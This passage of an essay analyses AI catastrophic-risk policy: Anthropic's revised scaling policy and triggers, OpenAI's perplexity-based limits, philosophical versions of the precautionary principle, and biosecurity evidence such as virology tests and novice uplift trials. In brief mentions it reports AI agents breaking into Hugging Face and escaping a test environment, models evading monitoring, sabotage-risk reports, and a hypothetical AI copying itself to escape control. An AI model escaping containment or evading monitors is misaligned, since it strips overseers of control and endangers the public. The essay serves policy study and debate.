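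A company can also change a trigger as its models approach it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its ASL-4 safeguards by the time it reached ASL-3. It then released Opus 4 under ASL-3 without publicly defining ASL-4, and a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated", according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

A more serious case involved Anthropic's threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that its newest model had not crossed this threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one, for AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that Anthropic also dropped a promise that, once a model crossed the lower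 threshold, it would make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks. By then it had begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models, and these reports included some of what the affirmative case would have covered.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes asking what triggers people would have written in 2020. The essay lists several likely ones, including behaviour that looks deceptive or misaligned, and argues that AI models have since met or nearly met them all without a pause. This is not a fair test of actual commitments, because triggers are easy to choose in hindsight. But people may well stop finding each new capability alarming as they get used to it, and writing a trigger down early is meant to prevent that.

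### Anthropic's new policy in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this language and separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards as a commitment, but protecting weights against theft by hostile states became only a recommendation for the industry.

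The old policy also let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. Williams and Freund explain that the company now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others do, or if it has a clear lead. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful companies would overtake it. Karnofsky added that he expected a long "grey zone" in which a company could not show that its models were safe and nobody could show that they were dangerous. He thought a company that paused during this period would seem to be crying wolf. He also thought Anthropic could not achieve the strictest safeguards in the time available unless it stopped or drastically slowed its work, potentially for years.

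Anthropic replaced the pause with a promise to publish a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to think that honesty was better than a promise the company would not keep. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They add that if the problem is competition, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

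The remaining threshold for AI research applies when progress speeds up by a factor of two. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its leading indicators showed a smaller speedup than that. METR saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July.

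Most of the researchers involved at Anthropic and METR leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed. But Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and did not take part in the investigation, concluded from METR's published findings that it apparently had been, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot easily settle the question.

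On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A forecast had therefore set off the trigger, with no requirement that harm be observed first.

Meeting the threshold did not require a pause. Anthropic's plans at this point include keeping records of all critical AI development, using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and doing more security research. Critics can say that Anthropic removed the pause requirement less than nine months before the trigger applied. Karnofsky could reply that a company facing a pause would have kept arguing that 1.97 is less than two. Both explanations are plausible, and together they suggest that a company is unlikely to enforce a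 trigger against itself when the consequences would be severe.

### Putting triggers into law

A law could make the consequence apply to every company at once. California, New York and the European Union already require developers to publish safety frameworks, but California and New York let each developer choose its own triggers. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers will restrain it at signs of trouble, by choice or because they must.

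Politico obtained a confidential draft of a more specific proposal from Anthropic. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, the law would block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. California's SB 53 uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk. But no test directly measures the size of a harm. Lawmakers would still have to decide which test results show that a model threatens such harm, and whether the government must prove the threat or the developer must rule it out.

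The main objection is that too little is known to write triggers into law. In 2024 Karnofsky himself thought it was "likely too early" to make companies follow specific if-then commitments, and warned that many current tests could look ill-conceived within a year or two. He thought practices might be mature enough for regulation about two years later. By 2026 he thought that detailed lists of safeguards made sense for risks at the ASL-3 level, but not for much more capable models. He preferred something like drug approval for those models, in which developers must make a case that the risks are low but can choose how to make it.

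This would let a legislature require safety without specifying every test. But it would put most of the burden of proof on developers, so it would not satisfy people who accepted if-then commitments as a way to avoid costs until someone found a danger.

Another difficulty is that triggers may need revising faster than a legislature can act. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some of the changes were useful corrections, such as the clarification in April that doubling the rate of progress meant progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. A legislature that had copied the February wording would have needed months or years to fix it. On the other hand, a company cannot rewrite a law on its own when a trigger becomes inconvenient. Lawmakers could put the duty in a statute and let an agency update the technical definition,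 as SB 1047 would have done with its computing threshold.

### OpenAI's proposal for limits based on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a trigger based on a calculation rather than a company's judgment. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely next words. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and a lower loss means better prediction.

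Developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two want safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

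Loss avoids some of the problems with capability thresholds. A developer can calculate it without eliciting a model's best performance, and its definition is less open to dispute than that of "substantial" help with a weapon. It may also be better than the computing thresholds in SB 1047, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who makes this point but is unsure that perplexity is the right measure. Mowshowitz calls perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures.

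Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published his company's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists them. Loss does not capture what models learn in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards them for doing tasks well. Developers can change the figure by adjusting how they train or test a model. A limit on loss could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

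OpenAI's models illustrate the first problem. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on an index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss than o3, about 0.876 compared with about 0.902, but it scores 137 and o3 scores 149. A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki had also allowed for other measurements, so the two companies disagree less than it might seem from the exchange. But adding measures brings back the need for judgement. Anthropic and METR had just spent months studying how much AI was speeding up research at one company, with access to its private data, and were still uncertain.

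A common limit would also need a common test. Each company currently measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the trends but not the figures. If they all used the same text, companies would have to keep it out of their training data, because a model predicts text much better after training on it. The promised safeguards are even harder to measure, since researchers have no comparable number for how well a developer understands its model.

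## The precautionary case for acting before harm is observed

Supporters of a precautionary approach think that regulating only after a trigger is met could be too late for the worst dangers, because tests may miss a dangerous capability and the damage may be irreversible. They think a plausible threat of this kind is enough to justify some rules.

Supporters of acting before harm is observed appeal to the precautionary principle, which goes back to West German environmental policy in the 1970s. It is a family of principles. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel treats every version as a combination of a harm, a condition about how much people know, and a recommended precaution. Changing any of the three can turn a mild principle into a very strict one.

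### Rio, Wingspread and the European Commission

Governments adopted the best-known version of the precautionary principle at a United Nations conference in 1992, as Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. In January 1998, a group of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others agreed on a stronger version at Wingspread, a foundation's headquarters in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting, published the text in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) contains guidelines for using the principle in the European Union.

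| | Threat | State of knowledge | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | No full scientific certainty | Cost-effective measures, according to each state's capabilities |
| SEHN (Wingspread) | Any harm to health or the environment | Some causes and effects not fully established | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity |
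| European Commission | Dangerous effects on the environment or on human, animal or plant health | Reasonable grounds for concern after a scientific evaluation, but no way to determine the risk with enough certainty | Proportionate measures, open to review, after an examination of costs and benefits |

The Rio version of the precautionary principle only bars governments from citing a lack of full certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They still have to decide which measures are cost-effective. Casado could probably accept this, since he asks for thorough research rather than certainty.

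The Wingspread group thought that existing policy presumed new products were safe and left victims to prove that a product had hurt them. Its statement instead puts the burden of proof on those who want to introduce the product. But the statement sets no minimum level of harm, so it would apply to an AI tool that might cause eye strain as well as to one that might help someone build a weapon.

The Commission took a position between the two. It said officials should start with as complete a scientific evaluation as possible. They may then pass a binding law, fund research or do nothing, and should review any measure as the science improves. The Commission also wanted each measure to make someone responsible for producing the missing evidence, much as Casper and colleagues want for AI. Makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives already had to prove their products safe before selling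 them in Europe. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, regulators may shift the burden of proof to producers in other cases, but only after examining each one.

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the lawyers Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already requires states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction. In their view, this duty follows from precaution, as a general principle of international law, combined with the human right to life. They compare AI with climate change. In 1991 Vanuatu's ambassador to the United Nations said that small island states could not wait for conclusive proof, because "the proof, we fear, will kill us".

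The best precedent for Druzin and his co-authors is a 2011 opinion from an international tribunal, which held that states sponsoring work on the deep seabed must take precautions when there are "plausible indications of potential risks". But courts have mostly applied the precautionary principle to the environment and public health, and a World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general principle of international law. Druzin and his co-authors are therefore describing how the law might develop more than its current state.

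### Sunstein's objection

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the best-known criticism of the principle, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects its strong versions because they lead "in no direction at all". Every option carries some risk, including regulation and doing nothing. Suppose a government bans a new AI model because it might help someone build a weapon. The ban might delay the discovery of a vaccine and let thousands of people die. A principle that forbids anything that might cause serious harm would therefore forbid both the model and the ban.

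Sunstein does not demand proof of harm before regulating. He thinks even a low risk of disaster may justify some expense, as it does when people buy insurance. He objects to a precautionary principle that seems to give guidance only because people look at some of the risks and ignore others. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so the harm a technology might do bothers them more than the benefits they would miss without it. They also worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, and an AI catastrophe is easier to picture than a drug that nobody has discovered.

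Critics often also complain that weak versions like Rio's are true but trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. The dispute over SB 1047 suggests that they aren't trivial, because the trade groups that opposed the bill came close to demanding a catastrophe as proof. Even the Rio version would therefore rule out an argument that people actually make.

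Steel points out that a strong version of the precautionary principle can still contradict itself even if it applies only when the evidence of danger passes some threshold. If the evidence that a regulation would do harm also passes the threshold, the principle recommends both adopting and rejecting the regulation.

### Gardiner's narrower principle

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to defend the precautionary principle in 2006 by limiting it to the cases where caution makes most sense. He started from a rule called maximin, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In his example, option A either pays you $100 or gets you shot, and option B either pays you $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds and follow maximin, you choose B.

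As a general rule, maximin is much too cautious. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of a choice between an option worth either 7 or 6 and an option worth either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, which means giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore borrowed three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls and added a fourth:

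- nobody has reliable information about how likely the outcomes are
- the worst outcome is unacceptable
- the people deciding care relatively little about what they would give up by avoiding it
- the threat is realistic

He thought climate change met these conditions. Cutting emissions would cost a lot, but he considered the cost manageable for the world economy.

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, replies that the conditions make the principle nearly trivial, since anyone would pay $1 to remove an incalculable chance of catastrophe. Real disputes are about expensive precautions, such as rapid cuts in emissions, which could increase unemployment and poverty, and he doubts that governments should care little about those costs. Steel adds that many decision rules agree in Gardiner's easy cases, so those cases don't show which rule to follow in hard ones.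 *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that no single rule captures people's intuitions about caution and offers a handful of practices from navigation as a better model.

Rules that sound equally cautious can lead to opposite decisions. The encyclopedia gives the example of a dying lake, where scientists disagree about adding a chemical. The chemical might save the lake, might be unnecessary or might fail, and in every case it would do some harm to animals that drink the water. Suppose losing the lake counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5. Maximin favours doing nothing, because the worst result of doing nothing is −12, while the worst result of adding the chemical is −17.

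The minimax regret rule compares each choice with the best that people could have done. If the chemical would have worked, doing nothing leaves them 7 points worse off, at −12 instead of −5. Adding the chemical never leaves them more than 5 points worse off, so the rule favours adding it. Minimax regret takes missed benefits into account, which matters a great deal for a technology as useful as AI.

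### Whether AI meets Gardiner's conditions

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against restrictions on the grounds that extinction estimates are unreliable. Their claim also supports Gardiner's case for caution, which begins from the condition that probabilities are unreliable. Anyone who cites this unreliability as a reason to wait has to explain why not knowing the odds favours waiting.

Sunstein thinks nobody has a basis for saying whether the chance of AI doing horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent. He adds that regulators are rarely completely ignorant, and that a range of estimates is sometimes enough to make a decision. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it. If some use of AI does $500 million of harm and brings benefits of at least $600 million, the government should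 not ban it. This method fails when the costs could be anything from zero to extinction and the benefits anything from zero to enormous wealth.

The precautionary principle may not depend on unknown probabilities. According to *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), a better basis is that people should give extra weight to worse outcomes even when they know the odds. Homeowners do something similar when they pay more for fire insurance than the average loss from fire.

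Extinction is an unacceptable outcome, but much of what lawmakers call catastrophic is not unacceptable in the same sense. Property damage of just over $1 billion can count as catastrophic under SB 53, yet a large hurricane can cause many times that, and people still choose to live on the coast. Legislators can weigh costs and benefits in the usual way for harm on this scale.

The hardest condition to meet in the case of AI is that people would lose little by avoiding the worst outcome. Sunstein thinks that eliminating AI's worst-case scenarios would also mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. A supporter of precaution could reply that a pause would only delay these gains and that life with today's technology is acceptable in the meantime. A healthy person in a rich country can accept this more easily than someone with a fatal disease, who may die before a cure that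 comes five years late.

How much people would lose depends on the rule. The public would lose little if companies that spend more than $100 million on training a model had to test it and protect its weights. But Gardiner's principle, as Steel summarizes it, also requires that a precaution be sure to prevent the catastrophe, and testing cannot guarantee that. A worldwide ban might come closer if governments could enforce it, but it would also require the greatest sacrifice. None of the proposed AI rules therefore fits Gardiner's principle neatly. Such a rule could still be a good idea, since his conditions were meant to identify the clearest cases for precaution.

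### What Sunstein and Steel would allow

Sunstein has defended special precautions against catastrophe for two decades. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he argues that people sometimes underestimate how much a small chance of an enormous loss should matter. Politicians also tend to put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein proposes a separate principle for irreversible harm, under which governments pay to keep the option of preventing it later.

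He is more guarded about maximin. In *Maximin* (2020) he calls it generally a bad rule for regulation because it is likely to reduce well-being, but attractive under certain conditions. His 2024 essay suggests asking how much worse the worst outcome is than the alternatives, and what people would lose by avoiding it. Regulators can often answer both questions roughly without knowing probabilities. If a new technology would bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst, banning it to avoid the loss would be foolish.

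Sunstein also imagines a society facing up to a thousand possible catastrophes whose odds it does not know. If it tried to eliminate them all, it might run out of money after the first and have nothing left for a very bad hazard with a 90 percent chance of happening. Governments face this problem because they must also prepare for pandemics and nuclear war, although testing AI models would use very little of their budgets.

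He still ends by supporting strong protective measures against catastrophic risks of unknown probability, including those from AI, when it would be imprudent to "wait and learn". If people take too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it". He offers no rule for deciding when waiting is imprudent, the question on which Casado and Wiener disagree. He admits that his concluding paragraphs might count as a "(mildly desperate) request for help".

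Steel proposes a stricter test, which he calls proportionality: a precaution should match how plausible and how severe the threat is. This test has two requirements. Consistency requires that the version of the precautionary principle used to justify a precaution not also count against it. Efficiency requires choosing the cheaper of the precautions that meet the consistency requirement.

Steel mentions a version of the precautionary principle that would ban any activity that might lead to irreversible harm. This version could not justify a ban on frontier models, because it would also forbid the ban itself, which might lead to irreversible harm by, for example, leaving the most powerful AI to less careful developers.

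A narrower version of the precautionary principle works better. Suppose a developer must secure a model's weights when tests suggest the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Nobody has comparable evidence that securing the weights would help anyone make such a weapon, so the principle doesn't also rule out the precaution it requires. Regulators could then look for the cheapest form of security that works.

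Steel's test answers Sunstein's objection that the precautionary principle leads to paralysis, but it cannot settle disputes about the facts. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, think restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. If their evidence is as good as the evidence for the original danger, a restriction fails the test.

### The argument from ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) give a mathematical argument for precaution in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They define ruin as a loss from which there is no recovery. A gambler who loses everything cannot make the next bet, however good it would have been, and an extinct species cannot return.

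Small risks of ruin add up when they are taken repeatedly. If an activity has a chance p of causing ruin each time, and the risks are independent, the chance of surviving it n times is (1 − p)ⁿ. Someone who takes a 1 in 10,000 risk once will almost certainly survive, but someone who takes it 10,000 times has a 63 percent chance of ruin, and that chance approaches 100 percent as the repetitions continue. A company that judges each new model separately could therefore take a reckless total risk through decisions that each look reasonable.

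This argument only works if the risk from each release stays about the same or falls too slowly to keep the total risk low. If the risk starts at 1 in 10,000 and halves with every release, the total chance of ruin stays below 2 in 10,000 no matter how many models the company releases. So the argument supports making each generation of AI safer at least as much as it supports stopping.

The paper also argues that ruin does infinite harm because the loss lasts forever. Any chance of ruin above zero therefore carries infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. But doing without AI also carries some chance of ruin, for instance from a pandemic that AI might have helped to stop. Both options would then have infinite expected harm, so comparing them on that measure could not show which is better. People could instead choose whichever option makes ruin less likely, but they would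 need the probability estimates that the argument was meant to avoid.

Taleb and colleagues avoid some of Sunstein's objections by limiting the precautionary principle to harm that is irreversible and spreads through a whole system. They apply it to genetically modified crops but not to nuclear power, whose harms they consider more limited and better understood. In other cases, they accept weighing precaution against other considerations. On this reasoning, the principle might cover an AI system that could copy itself across the internet and escape human control, but it would not cover a model that helps someone attack a single power station.

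Demanding observed harm would also be self-defeating if the harm were ruin, because by the time the evidence arrived it would be too late to act on it. But the same reasoning makes a ban hard to lift. Sunstein thinks genetically modified crops now look badly out of date as an example of a catastrophic risk. Taleb and colleagues would answer that a lack of disasters so far proves nothing about ruin. If they are right, no amount of safe experience could end a ban, which is a good reason to prefer the Commission's requirement of regular review.

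### What supporters of precaution say about AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar point in 2002 about existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. He argued that people cannot manage such risks by trial and error, because nobody would be left to learn from the error. Humanity has usually made technologies safer after accidents, so managing existential risks would require a different approach. However, his argument applies only to the final disaster, and people can still learn from smaller failures before it if any occur and companies report them.

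Bengio and colleagues, the four professors who wrote to California's leaders in support of SB 1047, made a less philosophical case. They admitted that the exact nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but called the risks "probable and significant enough" to require safety testing. They thought some could appear within years. Their argument therefore depends on a judgement about how likely the harm is, as well as on its size, and on the reader trusting their expertise.

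They compared AI with aircraft and medicines, which companies and governments have made remarkably safe. But investigators made flying safer partly by studying crashes, a method Bostrom thinks people cannot use for extinction. The comparison works better for the smaller catastrophes that SB 1047 mostly targeted.

The professors also wrote that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for reducing them. This overlooks that a company would still have to pay for tests and audits even if the danger did not exist. They did better in predicting that rejecting the bill would look like more of a mistake within a year, once more capable models appeared. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its extra safeguards nine months later. But no catastrophe had followed the veto, so opponents of the bill could say that California had lost nothing by waiting.

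In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024, Bengio, Hinton, Russell and 22 co-authors argued that developers of frontier models should have to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits. They also wanted large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Under their proposal, stricter requirements would take effect automatically, but only when models reached certain capabilities, and would relax if progress slowed. This resembles Karnofsky's if-then commitments, but it would have the force of law and place a heavier burden on developers.

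Opponents often describe precautionary rules for AI as premature or unscientific. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) replies that good evidence about AI is hard to get and that companies have a motive to keep it that way. She quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". She also cites a 2020 study which found that 88 percent of AI faculty at a few prestigious universities had at some point worked for or taken money from large technology companies.

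The tobacco comparison has limits, some of which Hiscott acknowledges. Cigarette companies hid evidence about a product that was already killing people, whereas several heads of AI companies have publicly warned about their own products. Green's "always" is too strong, as the history of drug regulation shows. Hiscott's proposals are moderate, and most of them are rules designed to produce evidence, which Casper and colleagues also recommend.

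### Whether any imagined catastrophe would be enough

If a catastrophe is bad enough, merely imagining it may seem to justify any rule. Someone could demand a ban on radio telescopes in case they attract hostile aliens. Druzin and his co-authors are open to this objection when they rely on general agreement that the risk of extinction from AI is "non-zero", because almost any danger that people can describe has a non-zero risk. Imagined catastrophes can also cancel each other out, as when one person fears that an unregulated AI will kill everyone and another fears that regulation will let a dictatorship build the most powerful AI first.

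One way to limit such arguments is to demand more justification when an intervention anticipates harm, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. Most defenders of precaution also set limits. Gardiner requires a realistic threat, and the European Commission requires a scientific evaluation that gives reasonable grounds for concern. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Resnik requires scientific arguments that the threat is plausible, but not that it is probable. These arguments might appeal to similar past cases or to how well the hypothesis fits with what scientists already know. The threat of an AI model helping a novice make a known virus would pass this test more easily than the threat of one inventing an unknown kind of weapon.

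These limits exclude the aliens, but they also weaken the claim that precaution does not need probabilities. As Sunstein notes, anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already judged it very unlikely. A defender of precaution needs some evidence for that judgement, even if much less than proof of harm. Gardiner, Resnik and the Commission would all have to decide whether a laboratory test, a forecast or a warning from experts is enough to make a catastrophe from AI credible.

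## What counts as evidence of catastrophic risk

Nobody can study an AI catastrophe before one happens, so all the evidence about it is indirect, such as a small accident, a test score or an expert's opinion. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, the biochemist Batalis (2026) suggests asking what the researchers behind any result measured and which claims that supports. A correct multiple-choice answer, for instance, may not show recall, because someone who cannot remember the capital of Laos may still pick Vientiane from a list that also contains London, Paris and Rome.

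Inferring catastrophic risk from a measurement requires further assumptions, a problem that doctors who use GRADE call indirectness. People who disagree about the evidence often disagree about these assumptions.

### Seven kinds of evidence

One sensible way to rank the evidence is by how many assumptions it needs, starting with the fewest.

| Evidence | What it can show | What someone must assume to get to catastrophe | Who accepts it |
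|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | AI has already contributed to some harm or escaped some control | Much larger versions can happen, and nobody will fix the cause first | Everyone |
| Uplift studies | People do a related task better with AI | The gain carries over to real weapons, and someone with a motive will use it | Nearly everyone, since they come closest to the research on marginal risk that Casado wants |
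| Capability evaluations | A model can answer questions or finish tasks that matter to a dangerous project | People can make use of the ability, and it removes the real obstacle | Supporters of if-then commitments and of disclosure rules |
| Misalignment experiments | A model can behave badly in a situation that researchers built | It would do so in ordinary use, with enough power to cause great damage | Many supporters of precaution |
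| Expert forecasts | What informed people expect | They have some sound basis for expecting it | Supporters of precaution, but not Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Theory | A way in which the harm could come about | The premises hold for real AI systems | Supporters of precaution |
| Historical analogy | Something similar happened with another technology | AI resembles that technology in the ways that matter | All sides, when it suits them |

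This ranking is only a rule of thumb. A theory as well tested as nuclear physics would belong at the top, and a careful trial deserves more weight than a vague report of an incident. An incident is most useful as evidence about the kind of danger it involved. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, people learned that models could escape a test environment, but not whether a model could help someone make a virus.

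Few people in the debate accept only incidents as evidence, though the trade groups that opposed SB 1047 came close. Many are inconsistent about what else they accept. Narayanan and Kapoor reject forecasts of extinction but draw lessons from the history of encryption, and Hiscott draws hers from tobacco. Analogies rank last as evidence because there are so many past technologies that almost anyone can find one that supports their position.

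### Virology tests and company evaluations

Some of the richest evidence on any catastrophic risk from AI comes from biology, but that evidence is mixed. The most alarming results come from the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical work in virology laboratories. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it picks out every true one. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), virologists working within their own specialities scored 22.1 percent, while the best model at the time scored 43.8 percent. In April 2026, SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the test, found that an early version of GPT-5.5 scored 52 percent, higher than any expert who had taken the test.

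The experts' low score is a reason to be cautious about interpreting the models' high scores. The experts scored 22 percent, with 15 to 30 minutes for each question and permission to look things up but not to ask a colleague. They work with viruses for a living, so people can evidently do the job despite scoring that low, and scoring 52 percent doesn't necessarily make a model a good teacher.

Developers also run their own evaluations, which have become harder to interpret. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 could help people make known biological or chemical weapons but had not crossed the threshold for new ones. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". When Anthropic released a successor, outside reviewers at MCNAIR urged it to develop new tests with third parties, run larger studies with human participants and conduct independent risk assessments.

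OpenAI had a similar difficulty with GPT-6.2 Astra. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of a test in which the model did weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. OpenAI admitted that it did not yet have even an "indicative threshold" for a worrying result. It also asked two experts in pandemic science to try to get ideas for new biological threats from the model, and they found it weak at this. OpenAI had a good reason to withhold the details, since publishing them might help an attacker, but outsiders therefore can't check the reassuring result.

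Some companies test people as well as models, usually in small groups. In 2025 Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which two groups of 10 novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. One group used Beam and the other used a rival model, Kimi K3. Nine of the 10 people with Beam and eight of the 10 with Kimi K3 scored zero.

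Reflection acknowledges that its result was not statistically significant. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much either model helps beyond what a search engine provides. Both companies graded written plans, which nobody tested in a laboratory.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial to put novices in a real laboratory, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that block dangerous requests.

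The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory, and the staff taught them only safety and the basics of using AI. They had to find their own methods and choose the right materials from an inventory that included useless ones. Together, the tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless, and Active Site, which ran the trial, notes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that scientists generally consider it simpler to build than influenza. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

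Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus, compared with five of the 76 people without AI (6.6 percent). AI therefore made no detectable difference to the main result.

The AI group did somewhat better on smaller measures. In cell culture, 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, although chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6 percent of the time. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached that step. The researchers also pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

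The researchers chose the size of the trial expecting 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish. The actual completion rates were lower, which left the trial with only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The main result is therefore fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not transform what novices could do, but poor evidence that they did not help at all.

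Estimating the risk of catastrophe from any of these figures takes another step. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. The estimated uplift for mid-2025 models is well below fivefold. Casado asked for this kind of research, and the results mostly support his position.

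### Why high scores and weak uplift can both be true

AI helps novices far more when the whole task is on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems and up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models were of about the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, so better models cannot explain the larger effect.

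This is partly because laboratory work requires skills that are hard to put into words, such as keeping cells free of contamination or noticing when they are unhealthy. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

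Novices may also get less help from a model than it can give. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. In the laboratory, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. But participants who used AI more did no better at cell culture, so lack of use is probably not the main reason for the weak result.

The models also gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* To assemble the DNA, participants first had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17, a task done entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 56 had seemed to choose correctly, but many of them had asked for extra pieces and later used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right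 method, and 12 of those (41 percent) succeeded.

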